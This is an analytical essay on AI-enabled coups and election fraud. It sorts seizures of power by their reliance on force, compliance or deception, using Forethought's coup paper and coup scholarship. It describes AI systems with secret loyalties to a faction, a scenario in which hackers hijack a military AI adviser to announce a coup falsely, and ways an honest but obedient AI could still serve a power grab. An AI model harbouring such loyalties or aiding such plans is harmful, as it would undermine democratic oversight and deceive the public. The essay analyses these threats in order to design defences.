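# Which AI-Enabled Coups and Power Grabs Depend on Deception, and Which Need Only Force or Compliance

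## Force, compliance and deception: how the pathways are sorted

A power grab is any illegitimate seizure or entrenchment of political control, whether it takes one night or ten years. Nobody can carry one out alone. Would-be rulers need soldiers who march or stay in their barracks, officials who sign orders and count votes, judges who rule in their favor or keep quiet, and a public that does not shut down the capital. Broadly, the power-seeker can force these people, deceive them, or rely on them to comply, which means that they do or allow what the power-seeker wants out of obedience, fear or legal duty, or for payment.

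Artificial intelligence could change the roles of force, compliance and deception in a power grab, since an AI system might steer the weapons, do the civil servant's job or write the propaganda. Developers can try to train an AI system to be honest, but its honesty would hinder a power grab only to the extent that the power grab depends on deceiving somebody. Routes to power differ a great deal in how much deception they require.

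### Coups, executive coups and gradual backsliding

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) draws on fourteen earlier studies to define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. The attempt doesn't have to involve any deaths, and it counts as a success if the plotters hold power for seven days. This definition excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979, because foreigners carried it out, and a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister to step down in 2008, because that was legal political pressure.

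A strict reading of the definition also excludes the head of an AI company who seizes a government from outside, though recent writing on AI treats such a person as one of the main likely perpetrators. So it makes sense to use "coup" a little more loosely, to mean an illegal and abrupt seizure of state power by people inside or close to the state, usually with force or the threat of it.

In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, the person grabbing power already holds the top office and removes the checks on it. Powell and Thyne dropped 52 such events from their list of candidates because the leader carried them out. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, describes the classic pattern, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. This pattern had become rare in democracies by the time she wrote, and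 she counts only Niger between 2000 and 2013. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups worldwide between 1950 and 2022.

Gradual backsliding is mostly legal. Bermeo defines "democratic backsliding" as any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy, so the term also covers coups. She calls the slow form "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on themselves one at a time, through statutes, referendums or friendly courts. The boundary with executive coups is blurry, because a leader can begin with lawful steps and finish by dissolving the legislature. Goldsmith accepts that self-coups overlap with incremental takeovers.

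*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three risk factors that AI adds. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI is openly designed to obey one person or a small group ahead of the law or any institution. This matters because even dictators have always needed other people's work, and those people could refuse. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI has an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. The third is exclusive access, where a handful of executives or officials have AI capabilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design that nobody else can match. The factors reinforce one another. For example, a company head with openly obedient AI researchers could order them to build secret loyalties into the next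 generation of systems. All three factors presuppose AI much more capable than any that existed when the paper came out in April 2025. The dangers of both kinds of loyalty also depend on AI systems working inside governments and armies.

Davidson and his co-authors classify the risks by where the power comes from. Those categories only partly track whether anyone has to believe something false. Singular loyalty is open by design, secret loyalty is hidden by definition, and exclusive access could be open or hidden.

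### The lion and the fox

The distinction between force and fraud is old, and it began as a moral one. In book 1 of *De Officiis*, a work on duties from 44 BC that Walter Miller translated in 1913, Cicero writes that people do wrong by force or by fraud. He associates force with the lion and fraud with the fox, and considers both beneath a human being. But he thinks fraud deserves more contempt, and that the worst offender is the man who takes care to look virtuous while cheating. Earlier in book 1, he writes that quarrels can be settled by discussion, which is proper to humans, or by force, which is proper to beasts.

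Machiavelli's *The Prince*, printed in 1532, reuses Cicero's fox and lion but reverses his advice. In chapter 18, Machiavelli argues that a prince must be both, a fox to spot snares and a lion to frighten wolves, and that the rulers who best knew how to use the fox have come out ahead. Pope Alexander VI, according to Machiavelli, did nothing but deceive people and always found more victims. Cicero considered looking virtuous while cheating the worst offence, but Machiavelli treats it as part of a prince's job. A smaller change is that Machiavelli contrasts force with law rather than with discussion, as Cicero had. This is useful because much of what a power-seeker needs comes through law and office, from people whom nobody has beaten or fooled.

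The same chapter describes how fraud and compliance work together. Everybody sees what the prince appears to be, but "few really know what you are", and those few dare not oppose the opinion of the many. So the prince needs to deceive only the crowd. The insiders know better, but they go along because they would otherwise stand alone. Neither the lion's force nor the fox's fraud quite covers their compliance.

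Force also overlaps with compliance. Powell and Thyne note that most coup attempts are bloodless, which suggests that troops in the street are effective mainly because people fear what they will do. Whether to classify that as force or compliance is partly arbitrary. It matters more here whether the fear requires a false belief, which it does when the army is imaginary but not when it is real.

### Lying, misleading, forging and concealing

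Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and lying is only one way of doing it. James Edwin Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. Under this definition, a lie can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade, and the comrade happens to be hiding there. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it, whereas deception requires someone to end up with a false belief.

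Misleading someone means giving them a false belief by saying something true. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. In a stock example, Mary spent last night with her former boyfriend Valentino. When her current boyfriend asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, she truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which suggests that she hasn't. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) gives the political example of a candidate who says that some people may have to pay more tax under a plan, knowing that it raises everybody's taxes.

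Forging works on the evidence. Someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer makes no statement, and so on the traditional account tells no lie, but certainly deceives people. A forged order or an invented intelligence report belongs to the same family, even though it has sentences in it. The forger manufactures a thing that other people would reasonably take as proof. Mahon's own definition of deception fits this well, because it requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence on which the false belief rests. (On this view, drugging a man until he believes in vampires does not deceive him. Writing a book that pretends to prove their existence does, if he reads it and comes to believe it.)

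Philosophers disagree about whether concealment counts as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that you can deceive a person by keeping a truth from them, for example by hiding the part of the newspaper that reports an earthquake, or even by leaving a mistake uncorrected. Mahon answers that ignorance is different from error. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia has not made the mistake of thinking it is Riga. The philosopher Joseph Ellin's middle position, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, is that deliberately withholding information is deception if the other person draws a false conclusion as a result.

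Mahon's distinction is more useful for sorting power grabs. Under it, concealment means keeping a fact from someone without asserting anything false. A conspirator can often do this by saying nothing, and so can an honest assistant. Once someone starts asking questions, the conspirator may need lies to keep the fact hidden, and the assistant's honesty begins to matter.

### The full-knowledge test

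The full-knowledge test is whether a plan for seizing power would still succeed if everyone whose action or inaction it needs knew the relevant facts, such as what the power-seeker intends, which documents are fake, and how many troops are on each side. If the plan would fail, deception is essential to it. If it would still succeed but with more money, bloodshed or delay, deception only makes it easier. If little would change, the plan does not need deception.

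The test is imprecise. If a plan would fail once everyone knew about it, someone has to stay ignorant, but silence is sometimes enough to keep them so. Whether deception is essential therefore also depends on whether anyone is in a position to ask. A minister who never thinks to ask about a secret unit will stay in the dark without being lied to, but an auditor, whose job is to ask, probably will not. Timing also matters, because a leader who secretly arms a private force needs others to stay ignorant only until the force is ready, and telling everyone the truth a week later changes little. There is also no sharp line between deception that makes a plan "cheaper" and deception that is "essential", since most plotters would abandon a plan if going without deception meant fighting six regiments instead of one.

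One plan can be open with some people and deceive others, so it is best to run the test on each audience separately. Four audiences cover most cases:

- the public, which votes, pays taxes, strikes and protests;
- officials and courts, who certify results, pass on orders and decide what is lawful;
- armed personnel, meaning the soldiers and police who supply force or withhold it;
- those who inspect AI systems, such as engineers, outside auditors and the officials who buy the systems.

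People who inspect AI systems are new to this list, and they would matter more as armed personnel disappeared from it. Forethought describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. If a government replaced its soldiers with machines, that check would pass partly to the people who examine whom the machines obey. A single plan can also depend on deception at one stage and much less at a later one. An AI system's secret loyalty has to stay hidden from inspectors, but once the system controls enough weapons, the public's beliefs about it matter much less.

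### Why private knowledge may not be enough

Suppose a president sends an illegal decree to ten provincial governors. The president can dismiss five rebels but not six, so each governor will refuse only if at least five colleagues refuse as well. The president justifies the decree with a security report, and each governor receives a private letter proving that the report is fake. All ten now know the truth but may still obey, because none of them knows that the others received a letter. A governor who thinks the others still believe the report will expect to be the only one refusing.

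It may not even help if each of them privately finds out about the other letters, because each can still doubt whether the others have found out too. Reading the letter aloud with all ten in the room removes those doubts, although nobody learns anything new about the report. The fact is then common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from the philosopher Jennifer Saul in which people in a totalitarian state recite official slogans that neither they nor their listeners believe. Saul doubts that this is lying. Roy Sorensen defines lying as just asserting what one does not believe, which allows the slogans to count as lies. Either way, the slogans may help the regime without fooling anyone about the facts, because each citizen hears the others recite them and cannot tell how many would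 stop if somebody else stopped first.

So a plan that survives the full-knowledge test may still fail if someone announces the truth in public. An honest AI system that answers each citizen in a private conversation informs people one at a time, like the letters to the governors. If everybody knows that it gives everybody the same answer, people can guess what others have heard, which partly has the effect of a public announcement. The size of that effect would depend on how many people ask, and on how many think others have asked.

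### Three scopes of AI honesty

An AI system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it follows. A third party is anyone else the system affects or addresses, such as a voter, a judge or a soldier. Using these two terms, we can define "honest AI" in at least three ways.

The narrowest standard of honesty requires that an AI tell no lies in its own voice. Tarsney discusses a similar 2021 proposal by Evans and colleagues, that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of its time should have recognised as too likely to be false. Users could then expose subtler tricks with follow-up questions, such as whether an impartial auditor would call the last answer misleading. Tarsney thinks the idea is useful but insufficient, because people who receive a campaign message usually can't ask follow-up questions, and a capable system could build up enough unearned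 trust that people wouldn't think to ask.

A wider scope also requires that the AI not mislead. Tarsney counts an AI's statement as deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Unlike ordinary definitions of deception, his standard doesn't require intention, because it is controversial whether AI systems have intentions. Forethought's appendix of suggested rules would also require AI systems to be "robustly truthful and non-misleading" when they deal with people who neither wrote their rules nor give them orders.

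Under the widest scope, the AI also refuses to help its principal deceive others. Suppose a president tells an AI system to write a memo in the style of military intelligence, reporting that the opposition is preparing an armed revolt. The president says that there is no revolt and that the memo will go to the press as genuine. An AI that only refuses to lie can write the memo, because it is addressing only the president, who knows the contents are false, so it is not lying. An AI that also refuses to mislead can write it too, if its rule covers only the people it is talking to. An AI that refuses to help others deceive has to decline.

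That proviso matters a lot, because Tarsney worries about AI-generated text regardless of who sends it out. If the memo's addressees include everyone who ends up reading it, a rule against misleading people already forbids the forgery. A developer who writes such a rule therefore has to decide which readers it covers.

Now suppose the president has the memo, from this AI or from somewhere else, and a reporter is asking the AI about it.

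| What the president wants | AI that tells no lies | AI that also does not mislead its listeners | AI that also refuses to help deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fake memo for publication | Does it | Does it | Refuses |
| Tell the reporter that the memo is genuine | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Tell the reporter, truthfully, that it bears an official letterhead, so that the reporter will think it genuine | Does it | Refuses | Refuses |
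| Decline to discuss the memo with the reporter | Can do it | Can do it | Can do it |

The refusal to write the memo is also the easiest to get round, because the president can deceive the AI. If the request is presented as part of a training exercise or a film script, the AI may help without knowing what it is helping with. Forethought makes a related point about misuse in general: some of a coup-maker's requests look like legal work, and the pattern may emerge only over many sessions. Deception can get round even the ban on lying, because an AI that has only the president's false reports to go on can repeat them to the reporter in good faith.

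The bottom row of the table is the one a power-seeker can rely on. An honest but obedient AI, which will not deceive anyone but otherwise carries out its principal's instructions, has no duty to volunteer the truth. On the traditional account, leaving something unsaid is not lying unless the silence has an agreed meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1987 California case in which Eric Luis Meza, a prospective juror, stayed silent and kept his hand down in response to questions. The court took that as answering no and convicted him of perjury.

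An AI under inspection could face a similar problem. If it refuses only the questions with embarrassing answers, the inspectors will soon learn that a refusal means the answer is embarrassing. To keep a principal's secret without lying, it would also have to refuse harmless questions on the same subject, and inspectors with the power to block a system can treat those refusals as a reason to block it.

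## Military coups: why plotters exaggerate their support

Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough to carry out a coup in the past, as long as the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. The rest of the army could usually crush a force that small, so we need to explain why it often doesn't.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent about 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups in Ghana. He argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. Danny Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), contrasts this with two older views. In the first, a coup is a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins. Singh objects that both sides want to rule the country, not wreck it, so the losers usually give up or run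 long before they are beaten. In the second, a coup is a kind of election among officers, who back whichever side they agree with. But most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that they were thinking of their own futures and of the soldiers under them, and that their politics had little to do with their choice.

Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes a definition of such a game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". A colonel who dislikes the president and hears that tanks are moving could be shot for joining the coup if the other commanders stay loyal, or for resisting it if they have joined. His choice depends much more on what he expects them to do than on his opinion of the president, and they are reasoning about him in the same way. So an army can end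 up on either side, and an unpopular government can last for years because each officer expects the others to defend it.

### Making success look inevitable

Plotters need to change quickly what all these officers expect. Capturing the main broadcaster lets them address every barracks at once, and each commander knows that the others are hearing the same thing. The ten governors, with their private letters, lacked this common knowledge. Singh made the same point about social media in a 2016 radio interview, On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, saying that Twitter spreads information well but privately.

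According to Orbach, Singh argues that coup plotters need to use their airtime to announce that they have already won and that the commanders who matter support them. Explaining why they are right wastes that airtime. The announcement is often false when they make it, but it can become true because people act on it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's review (2016).

The announcement has to be believable. Tom Davidson, who led the Forethought paper, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that plotters claim the backing of senior generals, say, rather than of everyone in the country. They also seize buildings that show who is in charge, such as a parliament, which has no tactical value but makes the claim look true when troops stand outside it. Singh adds that a general who shows his face on television is convincing because he would hardly risk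 it unless he expected to win. The Turkish plotters of 2016 had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, which Singh thinks cost them credibility. Opponents of a coup can use the same method. When officers attempted a coup in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos condemned it on television in his military uniform, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

After the announcement, the plotters' claim becomes more credible the longer nobody contradicts it. Davidson describes how this can happen in a single meeting. The plotters call the top commanders together and tell them that a coup is under way and that everyone present has agreed to it. Some have, but others only gave vague answers when the plotters sounded them out. Nobody objects, and the commanders' silence becomes common knowledge. They conclude that everyone in the room supports the coup, which may have been false when the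 meeting began.

Governments facing a coup also bluff. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Singh's account, as Orbach retells it, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's defenders. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the junta consisted of decrepit old generals whose troops were deserting them. The junta came to doubt that its soldiers would obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, so better information would have helped the coup.

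### Rank and success

If expectations decide coups, plotters whose claims are more believable should succeed more often. Singh tests this by comparing success rates by the leaders' rank. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) reports that, in Singh's worldwide data, almost 70% of coups led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40% of those led by majors and colonels and under 30% of those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Overall, 238 of the 471 attempts succeeded.

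Newer data show a similar gap. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, counted 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 and sorted them by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite. Attempts led by these elite insiders succeeded 76.4% of the time, and the rest succeeded 29% of the time. Their categories differ from Singh's because an insider need not be a general. They classify Gamal Abdel Nasser, who led two coups in Egypt as a colonel, as an outsider in 1952 and an insider in 1954, when he already sat on the ruling junta.

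The gap is large, but Singh's explanation is only one of several that fit it. He thinks that senior officers have the connections to make a coup look certain to succeed. Sutton suggests that they may just control more firepower. Hale thinks that when the top commanders lead a coup, the officers below them follow orders as usual. The difference matters for deception, because a colonel who joins in the mistaken belief that the rest of the army has joined has been deceived, while one who obeys the chief of staff may know exactly what is happening.

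Singh's other statistical evidence is that coups succeed more often where earlier coups succeeded, supposedly because officers have learned to expect success. Beth Rabinowitz doubts this explanation in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. She argues that officers could easily blame past failures on incompetent plotters, especially if they respect the new coup's leader.

### Grievances and loyalty

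Many accounts of coups start from grievances. Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022, on January 24 and September 30. Naunihal Singh says in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), that the officers behind the second coup accused the ruler installed by the first of doing a bad job against jihadists. Poverty, earlier successful coups, and a regime somewhere between democracy and dictatorship also make attempts more likely, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, which summarises Singh's results.

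This mostly answers a different question, since grievances help to explain why officers attempt coups and Singh's theory is about why coups succeed. But Singh also denies that public opinion matters to either. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he says there is "no evidence" for its influence. This seems too strong. Rabinowitz points out that plotters may get their message believed, or reach a microphone at all, only because the army already regards the government as illegitimate. She also reinterprets one of Singh's own cases, a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. The plotters had created a good deal of confusion about who was in control, but the attempt collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them.

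Orbach describes two more cases, both from before Singh's data begin. In Berlin on July 20, 1944, the conspirators assured other officers that the whole army had joined them. Some officers wavered, but few believed the assurances once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, because everybody assumed that soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied the centre of the city, and some undecided officers began to lean their way until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Orbach concludes that ideology matters more than Singh allows. He is right, but the cases also fit the coordination theory fairly well. Where everyone regards the emperor as divine, each officer can predict from his order what the others will do, and nothing the plotters claim is as convincing.

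The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder for Singh's account to explain. The plotters captured a major television station, but Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) write that this was the first time a civilian government in Turkey had stopped a coup by calling out its own supporters. They caution that middle-ranking officers led the attempt and that nobody knows how one led by senior generals would have gone. According to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*, the plotters had tried to win over a senior general, chief of staff Hulusi Akar, first by persuasion and then by force, and finally held him hostage.

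### How big does the bluff have to be?

A small model shows how the size of the bluff depends on the plotters' real strength. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Singh's data.

A share *a* of the army's units obeys the plotters whatever happens. Every other unit looks at *x*, the share of the army that it believes is with them. If *x* is below 0.3, none of these other units go along, and if it is above 0.7, all of them do. In between, the share that goes along is

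F(x) = (x − 0.3) / 0.4

Actual support then moves to the committed units plus the part of the rest that goes along:

new support = a + (1 − a)F(x)

The units see this new level, react to it, and so on. Support grows if the new level is higher than what people believed, and shrinks if it is lower. The tipping point *x\** is where the two are equal:

x\* = a + (1 − a)(x\* − 0.3) / 0.4

Multiplying both sides by 0.4 and collecting the terms in *x\** gives

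(0.6 − a)x\* = 0.3 − 0.7a, so x\* = (0.3 − 0.7a) / (0.6 − a)

For *a* = 0.1 this is 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46. Suppose the plotters control 10% of the army and convince everybody that they have 50%. Support goes to 55%, then 66%, 92% and 100%. If they convince people that they have only 45%, support goes to 44%, then 41%, 35%, 20% and finally 10%. If they tell the truth, nobody else joins them.

| Units that obey the plotters regardless | Support that others must believe in | Exaggeration needed |
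|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 46% | 36 points |
| 20% | more than 40% | 20 points |
| 25% | more than 36% | 11 points |
| above 30% | the true figure | none |

If plotters start with 35% support, an accurate announcement raises it to 43%, then 56%, 78% and 100%. Only the weak plot needs deception, although the two look the same to people on the street. RFE/RL reports that the Turkish government and opposition both put the 2016 mutineers at no more than 10 to 20% of the army. With these thresholds, the mutineers would have had to appear nearly twice their real size or more.

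The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody outside the plot moves below 30%. Suppose instead that units' thresholds for joining are spread evenly from 0% to 100% support, so that F(x) = x. New support is then a + (1 − a)x, which exceeds *x* by a(1 − x). This is positive whenever *a* is above zero and *x* is below 1, so even 1% of the army could win over the rest by telling the truth and waiting. Plotters need to bluff because other units are reluctant to join early.

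The model also leaves out units that would never join. If 20% of the army is unconditionally loyal to the government, plotters with 10% support must convince the others that they have about 57%, up from 46% without such loyalists. If more than 30% is unconditionally loyal, no bluff works for long, because support stays below 70% even if everyone else joins. Some of the joiners then leave again, which drives out more. Hitler's army may have been more than 30% loyalist.

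The model makes two other important simplifications. It counts every unit equally, whereas in a real coup the regiment next to the palace matters more than one on the border. It also treats committed units as never wavering, although in Moscow the plotters themselves lost confidence.

### Secrecy before the coup, bluff during it

Plotters want as much attention as they can get once the coup has started, but before then they try to hide their plans and any support they have. Varol (2017) remarks that coup makers "rarely shout their plans from mountaintops", and secrecy is also central to the account of coups as battles.

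The need for secrecy is another reason plotters bluff. Each officer they approach may report them. If every approach carried a 2% chance of betrayal (another invented number), a plot that approached 35 people would more likely than not be exposed. So plotters recruit few people, start with a small *a*, and exaggerate their support on the day of the coup to make up the difference.

Under the full-knowledge test, a typical small plot depends on both secrecy and a bluff about its support, since it would fail if the government knew about it the day before or if the army knew its real size on the night of the coup. An AI assistant can usually keep the plan secret by staying silent, but the bluff requires somebody to assert or imply something false to thousands of people. An AI whose only rule is not to lie in its own voice could draft the victory speech for a general to read out, but could not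 deliver it.

Some coups require plotters to hide their plans or exaggerate their strength, but not both. In 1980 the Turkish chief of staff and the other service chiefs took power together, down the normal chain of command. They had reason to keep the date secret, but their announcement that the military leadership had taken over was true. In 1971 the commanders had instead sent the government an open memorandum demanding that the prime minister resign and threatening that the army would otherwise take over outright. Hale notes that they had made no preparations to do so and that the top commanders were divided, but the prime minister resigned.

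### The hacked adviser

In one of Forethought's scenarios, the plotters bluff through an AI system. A military still has human soldiers but relies on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply such systems, but most personnel use the best one. A group of senior officials decides that the civilian government is about to compromise national security. Some of them are among the few people cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, and they hack that system. They use it to tell all military personnel at once that the coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. The officials seize the main government buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody in the military seriously resists.

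The AI adviser does the radio station's job of persuading officers that the coup will succeed. In some ways it does this better, because officers are used to trusting it and it can answer their doubts one by one. It speaks to them in private, which was Singh's complaint about Twitter, but that matters less if they know that nearly all their colleagues consult the same system. A general who publicly predicts victory is more credible than a machine in one respect, because he puts himself at risk by doing so. The adviser's track record would have to make up for that.

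If the plotters are few, this plan fails the full-knowledge test, and an honest AI adviser would be a real obstacle. If a colonel asked it how much of the army had joined, it might answer that three of the thirty brigades had declared for the coup and that the others had not reported. The colonel would then stay out of the coup, and so would his colleagues if they heard the same thing.

The adviser's honesty depends on how much access the hackers gain. If they can only give it orders, it can refuse to lie for them. If they can feed it false field reports, it may pass them on in good faith, although a careful system would state where the reports came from and how many it could not confirm. If they can alter or replace the model, its honesty training no longer offers protection. Forethought's proposed security measures include using advanced AI to harden critical systems and buying those systems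 from several independent suppliers. A second adviser would be especially valuable here if officers used it, because a bluff works only if nobody contradicts it.

An honest AI adviser can also help a coup. If the plotters really have 35% of the army behind them, the adviser can tell every barracks so, faster and with more authority than a radio announcement. If nearly all officers want the government gone but each believes the others are loyal, a truthful survey of their opinions could bring the government down in a morning. In Moscow, an honest adviser might have told the junta that it was much stronger than it feared. With fully automated forces, there may be nobody to persuade. Davidson suggests that 10% of the machines would be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

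The plotters might also order an honest but obedient AI adviser to stay silent about the coup. The adviser would deceive nobody, but officers would have to rely on whatever the plotters were broadcasting.

In the model, an adviser's forecast can decide whether a coup succeeds. Suppose the plotters have 10% support, which can either stay at 10% or rise to 100%, and a colonel asks the adviser whether the coup will succeed. The coup fails if the adviser tells every officer that it will fail, and succeeds if the adviser tells every officer that it will succeed and they believe it. Either forecast would come true, so a rule against false statements doesn't settle which one the adviser should give. The adviser could reply that the outcome depends on what officers do next, and partly on what it tells them. But to avoid tipping the army towards the plotters, it needs a rule about coups as well as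 a rule about honesty.

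## Fraudulent elections

Stealing an election sometimes requires deceiving far more people than a coup does. Coup plotters need to fool a few hundred commanders for a night, while an election involves millions of voters, tens of thousands of poll workers and often a court. But Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus and Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela both stayed in office using official results that much of the country knew were false.

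### False beliefs at each stage

*Alternatives to Liberal Democracy and the Role of AI* (Fink-Hafner, 2025) assesses elections with a 1997 checklist by the political scientists Elklit and Svensson of what a free and fair vote requires before, on and after polling day. Dividing these three stages slightly more finely makes it easier to see who has to believe what.

| Stage | False belief that fraud creates | Who holds it | Does the fraud fail if they know the truth? |
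|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The voter roll is accurate | Voters, observers, poll workers | Usually, if they find out early enough |
| Campaign | Something untrue about a candidate, or about how and when to vote | Voters | Yes |
| Voting | Everyone casting a ballot is entitled to; a polling station is shut or dangerous | Poll workers, voters | Yes, unless the poll workers are part of it |
| Counting | The totals match the ballots | The public, higher officials, courts | Only if they can and will act |
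| Certification | The declared winner won | Courts, police and army, foreign governments | Only if they can and will act |

Fraud in the voter roll has a deadline. Voters who discover an error months ahead can demand a correction, while those who discover it at the polling station may get only an apology. (A government can also bar its rivals or rewrite the election law, but it can do both in the open.)

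Campaign lies are the clearest case of essential deception, because nobody can make a voter alone in a booth act on a story she doesn't believe. Fink-Hafner mentions deepfakes that urged one Pakistani party's supporters to boycott an election, and others in which Joe Biden appeared to discourage Americans from voting. Anyone who recognised these as fake could still vote, as could anyone who disbelieved a false polling-day report of a fire or a broken machine. Intimidation doesn't require deception, because a real threat keeps people at home at least as well as an invented one.

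By the time votes are counted, those committing the fraud need nothing more from voters except that they stay off the streets. The people who falsify the totals know what they are doing. Certification then turns the totals into a legal result without adding new facts, and the outcome depends on the people who can enforce that result or refuse to.

The losing side can also lie about an election. Fink-Hafner warns that someone could use AI to fabricate a recording of a candidate admitting to having rigged the vote, and so provoke the other side's supporters into disrupting the count. The supporters would have to believe the recording, but an official who already wanted to block certification might need it only as an excuse.

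### Four exposed frauds

Opposition movements in Serbia, Ukraine, Belarus and Venezuela each produced strong public evidence of fraud within days of an election, but only the governments of Serbia and Ukraine fell.

| Election | Official result | Evidence against it | Police and army | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia (then part of Yugoslavia), September 2000 | Koštunica 49.0%, Milošević 38.6%, so a runoff | Opposition copies of local counts put Koštunica above 50% | Mostly stood aside | Milošević conceded in under two weeks |
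| Ukraine, November 2004 | Yanukovych 49.5%, Yushchenko 46.6% | Exit polls put Yushchenko clearly ahead | Divided, no crackdown | Yushchenko won a rerun, 52.0% to 44.2% |
| Belarus, August 2020 | Lukashenko 80.1%, Tsikhanouskaya 10.1% | Photographs of ballots and of local counts | Obeyed | Lukashenko stayed |
| Venezuela, July 2024 | Maduro 52.0%, González 43.2% | Tally sheets from over 80% of voting machines gave González 67%, Maduro 30% | Obeyed | Maduro stayed |

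Slobodan Milošević's electoral commission admitted that he trailed Vojislav Koštunica but put Koštunica just short of the majority needed to avoid a runoff. On October 5 hundreds of thousands of people converged on Belgrade, and some of them stormed the parliament and the state broadcaster. Most of the police gave way and the army stayed in its barracks. The commander of a feared special-operations unit had already promised the opposition leader Zoran Đinđić that his men would not intervene. Milošević conceded the next day.

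Viktor Yushchenko's supporters occupied the centre of Kyiv for weeks. Natalia Dmytruk, a sign-language interpreter on state television, ignored the newsreader and told deaf viewers that the official results were false. The interior ministry sent troops towards the capital, then recalled them after senior figures in the army and the security service objected. On December 3 the Supreme Court annulled the vote.

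Belarus had even larger crowds relative to its population, with well over 100,000 people in Minsk on some Sundays. Riot police detained thousands in the first few days and continued making arrests. Lukashenko is still in power. RFE/RL's *Belarus Releases 25 Prisoners After Lukashenko's Latest Talks With US Envoy Coale* reports that in September 2026 he released 25 prisoners in exchange for the US lifting sanctions on two companies.

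The Venezuelan opposition had the best evidence of the four. Each voting machine prints a tally sheet, and the parties' witnesses can take a copy. Volunteers scanned these copies and posted them online. The electoral council never published its own figures by polling station, and the supreme court confirmed Maduro's victory anyway. The security forces arrested about two thousand people, and Edmundo González fled to Spain.

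Maduro then governed for another seventeen months, until a US operation removed him on January 3, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Machado Calls for 2027 Vote, Questions Transparency of Venezuela Oil Deal*, 2026). González still did not take office. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and on October 29 she promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*, 2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado, back from exile, wants a presidential vote in 2027.

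In all four cases, the outcome matched whether the security forces obeyed, but four cases picked for their outcomes can't rule out many other explanations, and these four differ in other ways. Ukraine had a court willing to rule against the official winner, and its outgoing president, Leonid Kuchma, was not the candidate and never ordered a full crackdown. Vladimir Putin publicly offered Lukashenko police reinforcements.

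In Serbia, exposing the fraud also partly determined whether the police obeyed. Police commanders could see the crowds and guess who would be giving them orders the next week, much like Singh's officers on the night of a coup. The truth therefore probably helped to bring Milošević down by changing what armed men expected of one another. Exposure changed much less in Venezuela. Soldiers guard polling stations there, so many of them must have known the local result before the opposition published it. Fear, pay and surveillance may explain their obedience better than anything they believed about the count.

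### Fraud that nobody has to believe

The official figures in these elections suggest two kinds of fraud. In one kind, seen in Serbia and Ukraine, the results were close to plausible. When the Yugoslav commission revised its figures after Milošević left office, it gave Koštunica 50.2% of the vote, so the original fraud may have lowered his share by little more than a percentage point. A fraud that small is meant to convince people, or at least to leave judges and officers in doubt.

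Lukashenko's official 80% of the vote can't have convinced many people in Minsk. Maduro's official 52% was less extreme, but it conflicts with the tally sheets that the opposition collected. Those sheets gave González about 7.3 million votes, while the electoral council credited him with about 5.3 million nationwide. The uncollected sheets could only add to his total, so either the opposition had forged thousands of sheets or the official result was false.

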